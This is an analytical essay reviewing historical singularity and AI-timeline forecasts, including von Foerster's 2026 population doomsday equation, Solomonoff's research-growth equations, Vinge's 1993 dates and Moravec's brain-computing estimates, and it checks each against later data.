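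Dreyfus was right about the deadlines. Computers did not win the chess championship by 1967 or master translation soon afterwards, and context and ambiguity were as difficult as he thought. Muehlhauser considers his criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues find him remarkably prescient for an outsider, but add that people at the time had little reason to trust him over the experts.

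Papert had a better argument than Dreyfus about the limits of computers. Deep Blue won at chess largely by brute-force search, examining about 200 million positions a second, while a human player considers fewer than a hundred per move. Digital computers later mastered Go and learned to translate well. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all except problem solving. Neural networks' later results in mathematics have undermined that exception.

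Dreyfus was partly right even about Go. The program AlphaGo Zero uses pattern recognition to judge positions and combines it with search, much like what Dreyfus called "zeroing in" and "counting out". Dreyfus saw that rules and search alone would not be enough, but he wrongly concluded that a digital computer could not provide what was missing. Muehlhauser suggests that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. That reading is too generous, since Dreyfus called for "non-digital automata".

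## The population equation that pointed to 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) derived their date from an equation and published every number in it, whereas Good and Simon mostly gave dates without showing how they reached them. The three worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. That date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

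The forecast was about human population, not AI, but it predicted a singularity in the strict sense, with a quantity going to infinity on a definite date. People have since applied the same kind of curve to AI.

### Why growth might speed up

Let N be the number of people and a the yearly births minus deaths per person. The population grows by a × N people a year. If a is constant, this growth is exponential. At 2% a year, for example, the population doubles every 35 years.

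Biologists usually assume that the per-capita growth rate, a, falls as the population, N, rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. In the simplest version, the population follows an S-shaped "logistic" curve and levels off. This curve describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. They can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition might cope better with hazards and raise living standards, so a would rise with N. They wrote this as a = a₀ × N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. Solving the equation gives

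N = K / Tᵏ

where T is the number of years left until a date they called doomsday, and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k.

### How the curve reaches infinity

The mathematics is easiest to see when k is 1, which is almost exactly the published value. Then N = K/T, so 1/N = T/K. As T counts down, 1/N shrinks by the same amount each year until it reaches zero on the predicted date, which makes N infinite.

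Under exponential growth, 1/N also shrinks, but it halves with each doubling of the population, from 1 to ½ to ¼ to ⅛. It never reaches zero, so an exponential curve is finite on every date.

Another way to see the difference is through doubling times. On the 1960 curve, which mathematicians call hyperbolic, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after that 16, then 8, then 4, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years. Chalmers's speed explosion uses the same series, and so, in effect, do the equations for AI progress that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. (The 1960 authors put the doubling time at 0.445 of the time left. This looks like an arithmetic slip, since their own formula gives 0.50.)

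### Fitting the curve

To find the constants, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They left out any that seemed to repeat another source. They then used least squares, a standard method that chooses the constants with the smallest total squared error, and got:

- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009
- doomsday = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years

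The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, which is impressive for a formula with three constants covering two millennia.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also calculates how closely earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday using the same equation and the evidence of their day. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These margins are measured from the paper's own date, because doomsday hadn't happened. They show that the older data pointed to roughly the same curve, but they can't show that the population would stay on it.

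Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot were also reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point. That percentage is based on years since the time of Christ. Over the extrapolated years, their equation takes the population from about three billion to infinity.

Running the equation backwards also gives a strange result: it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, when the highest available estimate for the age of the universe was 24 billion years. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that the assumption that people communicate must lose its meaning that far back, but gives less attention to whether it would hold in the future.

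### The formula against the census

In 1960, 66.87 years remained until the predicted date. Raising that to the power 0.990 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion people. The same calculation gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the real population was a little over 6 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when it was just under 8 billion.

The table compares the formula with the years in which the population reached each billion. Population Review's *World Population* (2026) takes those years from the United Nations. The last row uses the UN projection for 1 July 2026 given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

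| Year | Formula (billions) | UN figure (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

*Formula values are for the start of the year, except in the last row.*

For about thirty years the formula's population estimates were, if anything, too low. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010), Willms noted that the population was still above the formula's estimate in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the model no longer fitted when he added the data since 1960, so he proposed curves that level off instead. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed by Gibbs in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), dates the start of the formula's failure to about 1993.

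The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the total population did. The population grew by about 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, faster than the formula's 1.7%, but by only about 1.7% a year between 1974 and 1987, when the formula required 2.2%. Growth had peaked in the late 1960s, but the population had built up enough of a lead over the formula in those years that the total still seemed to fit in 1990. By the early 2000s, growth had fallen to roughly 1.2% a year, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, while the formula required 3.7%.

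We can already judge the formula, although its margin of 5.5 years allows for doomsday as late as 2032. Even if we move the date to the end of that range and keep the other constants, the formula gives 31 billion people for July 2026, nearly four times the real number.

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, places the forecast in a long tradition by collecting about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, most of them religious. Unlike most prophecies that name a day, the equation could be proved wrong before its date arrived, because it gave a population for every year along the way. It had clearly failed by 2000.

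### How literally the authors meant it

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and pointed to the error margin in the paper's small print. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but a margin of five and a half years on either side is too wide to identify a specific day.

Von Foerster and his coauthors also did not expect infinitely many people. The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and the rest of the paper argues for making sure that it doesn't. Only some reporters in 1960 included this condition. Science News left it out of the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* explained that von Foerster "does not really believe" the literal prediction and was using the equation to get attention.

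"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" satirized both sides of a debate about population. Optimists thought technology would always feed more people, and pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and his colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, since technology had kept up for a hundred generations, but concluded that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" instead of starving.

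Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed birth control, managed by a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Births would have to match deaths, which in 1960 meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The proposals they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They also mentioned sending people into space, but regretted that the travellers would not be allowed to return.

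The computer scientist Luis Rocha knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) calls the paper tongue-in-cheek and says von Foerster wanted both to urge action on population and to show how hopeless it is to assume that a system will keep behaving as it has. Rocha is an admirer recalling these discussions many years later, but his account fits the paper's closing pages. It fits less well with the passage on Charlemagne and Napoleon, where von Foerster and his co-authors seem quite proud of their curve.

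When the day came, people mostly treated the prediction as the joke it had been. The Complexity Science Hub, a research centre in Vienna, where von Foerster was born, hosted a two-day Doomsday Conference on failed forecasts, according to Life.ru's *В Вене собрались учёные обсуждать «несостоявшийся конец света»* (2026). LiFO's *Παρασκευή και 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) reported that some scientists in the city joked that they had already phoned their partners to say goodbye.

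### Why the growth law failed

Fertility fell as people grew richer. The authors had reasoned that a larger, better organised population would live better, and that better living would raise the growth rate. Better living did raise it for a while, because fewer children died. But as parents gained money, education and access to contraception, and came to expect their children to survive, they chose to have fewer. Women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and now have 2.3, the "little over two" the authors had asked for, according to UN figures in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Some governments restricted births, China's most forcefully, but fertility also fell in countries that did not restrict them.

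The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026), thinks the equation could never have worked as a forecast, regardless of how many children parents wanted. Much of the acceleration in population growth in recent centuries came from falling death rates, especially among children, and a death rate can't fall below zero. Once death rates can fall no further, only more births could keep growth accelerating, and fertility has a biological limit.

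Under the formula, the population would have been growing by about 14% a year in 2020. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, so even if nobody died, each would have needed to have a baby about every 21 months. By the start of 2026, each would have needed to have more than four a year.

So this failure counts against the growth law itself. Good's intelligence explosion was never tested, but here every part of the feedback loop existed and was operating. The population more than doubled and people communicated far more than in 1960, yet growth per person fell. Someone could defend the paper by pointing out that its prediction was conditional, but a growth law is no help in forecasting if it applies only until growth departs from it.

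The economist Javier Birchenall, also quoted by News.at, says the error was treating a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law. He does not dispute the mathematics, which correctly describes faster-than-exponential growth. He also warns that projecting today's falling birth rates forward unchanged would repeat the mistake.

### Was a singularity cancelled?

In a 2019 essay, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the curve had described a real feedback loop, which ran for most of human history. More people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. As long as most extra output led to extra people, both population and the world economy grew faster and faster. Around 1960 this stopped, because people used their wealth to live better rather than to have larger families. Technology kept improving,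 but the economy's growth became closer to ordinary exponential growth.

Alexander suggested that AI could restore the link. If a computer can do the work of a researcher, money can buy more researchers directly, without waiting for people to have and educate children. Their discoveries would make more money, which would buy more computers. Unlike Good's explosion, this wouldn't require machines much cleverer than people, and having a great many machines might be enough.

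This argument identifies which part of the old loop failed, but Ediev's account explains part of the same curve more simply. He finds that the equation fits the data extraordinarily well from about 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century. If most of the acceleration in that period came from more children surviving, it was a one-time change that was bound to end, and the population may never have been heading for a singularity. The two explanations can be partly combined, since better technology is one reason fewer children died. Population figures for earlier centuries are educated guesses, so it is hard to tell a hyperbola from a few separate spurts of growth.

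A repaired loop also needn't produce a singularity soon, or at all. Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size raised to some power p. It then reaches infinite size in 1/(0.03 × p) years. If p is 1, roughly the value in the population equation, that takes 33 years. If p is 0.1, it takes 333 years, and if p is zero, growth is exponential and the economy never reaches infinite size. The value of p depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. There is some reason for pessimism, since the world has many times more researchers than in 1960 but rich economies don't grow any faster. Chips, power stations and laboratories also take time to build, which could slow an AI loop much as biology would have slowed the human one.

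Alexander could fairly reply that any real curve bends before infinity, but that growth could still become extremely fast first. The looser senses of "singularity" require only that. But his argument is about what would happen if AI could replace researchers, and it gives no date for when it will.

### A Tuesday in 2034

People still predict a date for the singularity by fitting hyperbolas to data. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-serious essay from February 2026, applies the method to five measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test; the amount of text a dollar buys; the gaps between major model releases; the share of code written with an AI assistant; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The resulting date is a Tuesday in 2034, and the essay includes a countdown to the millisecond.

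The essay openly acknowledges how little supports this date. A hyperbola that reaches infinity far in the future looks almost like a straight line, so a computer can fit one to nearly any rising series, and the "singularity" then lands wherever the search stops. To avoid this, the essay looks for series that fit best at a particular date and worse on either side of it. Only the count of papers passes this test, and without it the date jumps to the edge of the search range. Correcting three wrong test scores that a reader found didn't move the date, because the test scores had never influenced it.

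The author concludes that human excitement is accelerating while the machines improve at a steady rate. The claim about excitement is plausible, though a count of papers using a fashionable word is a poor measure even of that. The claim about the machines doesn't follow, because a score out of 100 has to flatten as it nears the top, however fast the machines are improving, and one of the five series had only two data points.

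Von Foerster and colleagues had a better case in 1960. They had 24 data points and a reason to think that more people would lead to faster population growth. Nobody has proposed a law by which papers about emergence must lead to more papers until their number becomes infinite.

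## Solomonoff in 1985 and Vinge in 1993: forecasts still open

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference and helped found algorithmic information theory, applied a curve like the population equation to AI research. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he calculated that the combined research capacity of people and machines would become infinite in about 2036. In 1993, Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030 without using equations. Both forecasts are still open, although some lists of failed predictions include Vinge's.

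### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff divided progress in AI into seven milestones, A to G. Milestone A was the Dartmouth conference. Milestone B would be a general theory of problem solving, including what people call creative problem solving. The theory would have to explain how a machine learns from data and its own experience, devises new concepts, and stores information, and how to run all this on real computers.

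Solomonoff thought Milestone B could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, but that 2 to 25 years was much more likely. Too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs that rely on many facts about one narrow field, was drawing graduate students away from it. He expected the later milestones to follow fairly quickly.

| Milestone | Achievement | Expected wait | Possible dates | Likelier dates |
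|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | General theory of problem solving | 1–50 years from 1985 | 1986–2035 | 1987–2010 |
| C | Machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5–10 years after B | 1991–2045 | 1992–2020 |
| D | Machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5–10 years after B | 1991–2045 | 1992–2020 |
| E | Near-human problem solving in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D | 1994–2048 | 1995–2023 |
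| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | 2004–2058 | 2005–2033 |
| G | Many times that capacity | Depends on spending | About 2036 | – |

*The dates for E and F take "a few years" to mean three.*

Solomonoff called Milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, the most critical bottleneck, but AI developed in a different order. No such theory is widely accepted, although the range of dates he thought more likely for one ended in 2010. Large language models can already read almost any English text, which meets Milestone D. AI systems also help with the research that produces their successors, which arguably meets Milestone C, and in mathematics they have arguably reached Milestone E.

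Solomonoff thought a Japanese project to combine many expert systems in one very fast computer might produce something resembling Milestone E without a theory. He suspected the project would hit serious limits, because expert systems imitate conscious reasoning and much of human thought may be unconscious. His prediction about English was more successful. He thought a machine would have to learn the language, because word meanings vary with context in too many ways for people to program them all.

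### How the equations reach infinity

Once machines can do research, they can help make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers mean more machine researchers for the same money. Solomonoff described this loop with five quantities:

- t is the time in years from the start.
- c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. The human community alone is 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, set to 1 at the start.
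- R is the rate of spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- A measures how quickly researchers make computing cheaper.

The model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the research community grows each year by the money spent times what each dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar, x, grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that people alone would double x every four years, so the constant of proportionality, A, is ln 2 ÷ 4, or 0.1733. If machines double the size of the community, x doubles every two years instead.

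To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = Acx. Since Rx is the same as dc/dt, this becomes dx/dt = (A/R) × c × dc/dt. Integrating from the start, when c and x are both 1, gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Substituting this into the first equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For any R above zero, c becomes infinite after a finite time. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and c is roughly 11.5 divided by the number of years left until then. The 1960 population equation has the same form when k equals 1.

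Solomonoff gave the time to infinity as 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Exact integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so his figures are five to seven weeks too long. Cutting spending (R) to a hundredth lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because human researchers keep making computing cheaper regardless.

### From 2025 to 2036

To turn these waits into dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. He put the number of creative scientists and engineers in computer science at several thousand at most, so he assumed that 10,000 such machines, costing $100 billion, would match that community. If prices halved every four years, the total cost would fall about a thousandfold by 2025, to $100 million. Starting in 2025, spending $10 million a year would make R equal to 0.1,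 and c would become infinite about 11 years later, in 2036.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that his price for a brain might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. If the price halved every four years, that would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he also thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed by at least as much. The parts of one large machine can share all their information, while scientists have to talk to each other, so a machine ten times as big might do far more than ten times as much research. He thought the two errors would partly cancel.

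Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, which he called "a bit high". He warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid. He thought the most critical part of the forecast was the continued fall in the cost of computing. Past falls had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. He still thought it very likely that the community could grow a hundredfold within the 11 years, which would be enough for Milestone G.

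That compromise is less cautious than it sounds, because nearly all of the growth comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the community takes about five years to double, almost ten to reach ten times its original size, and about one more to reach a hundred times. By then, the price of computing has to halve every two weeks, which is hard to imagine for any manufactured product. If the equations break down near infinity, they could easily break down before the community has grown a hundredfold too.

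AI companies now spend more than a thousand times the $10 million a year Solomonoff assumed. If we keep his other assumptions and raise spending to $10 billion a year from 2025, R is 100 and c becomes infinite in about six months. This didn't happen, so although his date of 2036 is still open, at least one assumption behind it is wrong. Perhaps nobody in 2025 could buy a machine that did all the work of a computer scientist for $10,000, or perhaps extra researchers don't make computing cheaper as smoothly as the second equation requires.

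If the hundredfold growth happened, it would be a singularity in the sense used here. Solomonoff compared it to introducing relativity, cars, aeroplanes, space travel, lasers and computers in a single year. He hoped intelligent machines would explain new technologies to people and predict their social effects, and thought people would be foolish to use any technology they could not understand.

### Vinge's thirty years

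The abstract of Vinge's 1993 essay begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He predicts that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He presented the essay in March 1993, which puts the deadline in March 2023. In the main text he repeats the thirty years but adds that he would be surprised if the event happened "before 2005 or after 2030".

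Many readers know only the abstract of Vinge's 1993 essay. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects AI predictions, quotes only the abstract on its page *Vernor Vinge*. It marks the forecast as closed in 2023, on the grounds that thirty years had passed without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* also opens with the abstract. A later reprint, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, contains only the main text, where the forecast range extends to 2030.

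Closing the forecast in 2023 ignores that range and misreads the abstract. Vinge wrote there that by 2023 people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, not that they would have created it, and that the human era would end some time later. This is a fine distinction, since it's hard to know whether anyone can build such a machine until someone does. But the website is also inconsistent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted AGI for around 2030, plus or minus a year, and Boys Who Cried AI keeps his forecast open until 2031, the end of his range. The same rule would keep Vinge's forecast open until the end of 2030.

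This gives Vinge's defenders only limited comfort, because most of his range has passed. Suppose that by "surprised" he meant a 10% chance, half of it before 2005 and half after 2030, and that he spread the other 90% evenly over the years between. By the end of 2026, about 81% of his probability would fall in the years up to then. If the event hasn't happened by that point, nearly three-quarters of the remaining 19% falls between 2027 and 2030. He could still reasonably expect to be right, but anyone who had doubted his range from the beginning would now have more reason to.

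Whether the event has already happened depends partly on what counts as superhuman intelligence. Vinge's definition was broad enough to include people working with computers, and he wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He later took seriously a "soft takeoff" as well, a slow transition to a world of superhuman intelligence. Vinge (2005) allowed that people might disagree about when it began and ended, and therefore about whether it had begun by 2030.

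### Charles Platt's complaint

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for the previous thirty years. Someone can repeat a forecast of "within thirty years" every year without the deadline ever arriving. In response to Platt's complaint, Vinge named the years 2005 and 2030 so that he would not be "guilty of a relative-time ambiguity".

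Unlike Good, Vinge did not push his dates back as the years passed, so the last of them was 37 years away in 1993 and 20 years away in 2010. In comments from 2003 that appear in the reprint, he said the range was still reasonable. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) reports that his friends had started asking whether the singularity was on schedule, and that he answered yes.

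Vinge later became more guarded about whether the singularity would happen at all. In 2005 he said it was "not at all a sure thing", only the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. His forecast would therefore not count as wrong if a nuclear war before 2030 prevented the singularity, an exception the 1993 wording did not clearly allow for.

Fixed dates let people eventually check Vinge's forecast, but that answers only part of Platt's complaint. Platt had also implied that thirty years of failed claims were a reason to distrust the next one, which is an early form of the inductive argument. Vinge didn't really reply to this, though his essay suggests, without saying so directly, that the earlier enthusiasts lacked powerful enough computers and that his own generation would soon have them.

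### Dates from the hardware trend

Vinge described four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build an AI, or a large computer network might "wake up" along with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination was superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depend on better computer hardware, and he based his dates largely on its steady improvement. In 2003 he added that the fourth depends on hardware too, though less directly. Having several routes made him more confident, but if all four depend on hardware, slower progress there could delay them all.

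Vinge showed no calculation for his range, but it likely came from a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, which the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as the brain was 10 to 40 years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge reported this in his essay, and his own range is nearly identical.

If that is where the dates came from, he left almost no time for developing the software. Yet he thought the software would probably take many false starts, and that self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Both beliefs should have led him to add some years to the hardware dates.

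The workshop also showed how uncertain those dates were. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another thought single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, which would make the gap as much as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the first gap takes about 20 years, until 2012, and closing the second takes about 66, until 2058.

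Vinge (2005) warned against this kind of reasoning in an April talk to computing professionals, telling them not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", or any other single projection. He recommended working out several scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. His own scenarios included a singularity and a future in which hardware stopped improving.

### Signs that no singularity is coming

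In 1993, Vinge described the symptoms he expected of an approaching singularity: machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. Twenty years later, a contributor to the online magazine Edge (2013) reviewed Vinge's essay and concluded that "all the symptoms are absent". The contributor argued that a singularity had no business model and that no powerful group wanted one, least of all a commercial company like Google. That argument has held up poorly, because several companies now say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said in 2026 that we are in "the foothills of the singularity".

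Vinge also described what the world would look like if no singularity was coming. In the 1993 version, the brain is far more powerful than most people thought, or machines cannot think. Hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because the design work has become too complex and nobody can automate it. People have some very powerful computers, but none ever becomes aware.

In 2003 Vinge decided that he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, which was that people might build the hardware but never learn to write the software. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. By this law, if hardware goes from a thousand times some starting level to a million times, the software gets only twice as good. He suggested watching progress with large software projects and in applying ideas from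 biology to large parallel computers.

Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) gave the fullest account of this failure, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, ambitious software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. An automated air traffic system, for example, might send a dozen aircraft to the same place at once. Customers stop paying for faster chips they can't use, so manufacturers slow down and hardware stalls, though no law of physics prevents further progress. Data storage keeps improving longest, which leaves people with excellent entertainment and enormous databases that no software can properly exploit. In 2040, nerds in old people's homes are still waiting for the singularity.

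Most of this hasn't happened. The speed of individual processors leveled off in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept raising total computing power by running more processors in parallel, and demand for the fastest chips has grown enormously. Large software projects still fail. But the second trend has developed as Vinge hoped, since neural networks, which borrow loosely from biology, let researchers train machines to do things that nobody knew how to program. The half-joking law now looks wrong, or at least outdated.

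These are all signs that a singularity will never come, but Vinge's forecast could also fail if the singularity comes late. If computers and AI keep improving and the first superhuman machine appears in 2045, he will have been wrong by 15 years even if none of his warning signs ever appear.

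## Moravec and Kurzweil: dates drawn from the growth of computing

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose hardware estimate was probably the basis for Vinge's dates, had been comparing the falling price of computing with the power of the brain since the 1970s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar reasoning to reach two well-known dates that have not yet passed: 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

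### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

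1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

Moravec thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a summary of his book on the subject, he put the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS, a million times too slow. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the 1990s. At those rates, the increase would take 40, 30 or 20 years, and Moravec settled on the 2020s.

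In 1988 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10 million MIPS, a figure he restated in *The Universal Robot*. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, specialised structure and a poor guide to the dense tissue of the cortex. He counted the signals that pass between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that the useful result of a computation matters more than the number of signals, and that his own figure could be too high or too low.

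The table shows when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing under each estimate, starting from 100 MIPS in 1997.

| Estimate for the brain | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS (Moravec, 1988) | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec, 1998) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg) | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

If the estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times too low, the predicted date is only three to seven years too early. A wrong doubling time can cause a larger error, and nobody in 1997 could know how long yearly doubling would last.

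Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate. He thought it plausible that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

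### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec's earliest dates were much too early. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that when he first wrote up the idea in 1974, he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the necessary computer in about ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in a decade, which would put human equivalence "within reach" for a million dollars. By his own later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million dollars bought about 1,000 of the roughly one million MIPS he needed.

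Moravec's best-known dates come from *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have the power of a human brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. He expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028, though readers disagree about whether he meant hardware or intelligence. Kirkus Reviews also quotes him as believing that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", or by 2038.

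Some lists of failed predictions give a different date. AGIRecord's *Hans Moravec* marks the 1988 forecast as closed in 2010 and quotes him as expecting computers with humanlike abilities around that year. This doesn't fit the book's other dates, since 2010 was his deadline for the supercomputer. Moravec himself slightly misremembered the forecast in 2004, when he recalled the price of the later machine as $10,000.

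Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, because he now extrapolated from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. That alone should have delayed his predicted date, but computer prices had also started falling faster. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so he still expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain before 2030.

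In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040. He allowed 30 or 40 years for a millionfold gap in computing power to close, although it would have closed in 20 if power had doubled every year, which he said was the current pace.

### Enough computing, but no household robot

The supercomputer Moravec predicted arrived early. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, his 1988 figure for the brain. The cheap machine was also early if graphics hardware counts, since the PlayStation 5, a $500 games console released in 2020, can do about 10 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Moravec's 1998 figure is ten times higher, and progress toward it was slower than he hoped because computing prices stopped falling as fast as they had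 in the 1990s.

Robots did not gain the abilities Moravec expected by 2010, even though the computing power arrived. In the 1999 article, he predicted robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. By 2010 people could buy small robot vacuum cleaners, which he had correctly described as the first step, but no robot that could do all those chores. A 2008 update of the article, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, still described computers as "no match" for humans at recognition and navigation.

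Lack of computing power can't explain this failed prediction. Moravec thought a lizard's mind needed only 5,000 MIPS, and high-end desktop computers had already reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999. He assumed that ability follows computing power, and said it would count against this assumption if robots had enough power to match an animal or human's whole brain but still lacked some of its skills. By that test, the absence of a robot with a lizard's abilities is evidence against his assumption, but it is weak because programmers might simply have needed more time.

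Moravec expected robots to advance from the level of a lizard to that of a mouse, a monkey and then a human, much as Good had wanted to start with a lizard. AI instead became good at mathematics and language before it could do housework. Moravec's 1998 paper describes this order better by comparing human abilities to a landscape that computing was slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He was right that proving theorems would be easier for machines than tidying a room, but wrong about social interaction, at least in writing.

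### Was AI waiting for hardware?

Moravec answered critics who pointed to AI's decades of disappointing results by arguing that researchers had lacked computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. On this account, AI had barely begun, and its failures were weak evidence of what would happen once researchers had better computers.

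The economist Robin Hanson doubted that computing set the pace of AI progress. He asked why, if it did, funders shouldn't fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20. If funders fired half of them and spent the savings on computers, the hardware would be ready in year 19. If they kept only ten researchers, it would be ready in year 14. But Moravec didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error by then, which conceded that hardware would not be enough without people to experiment on it.

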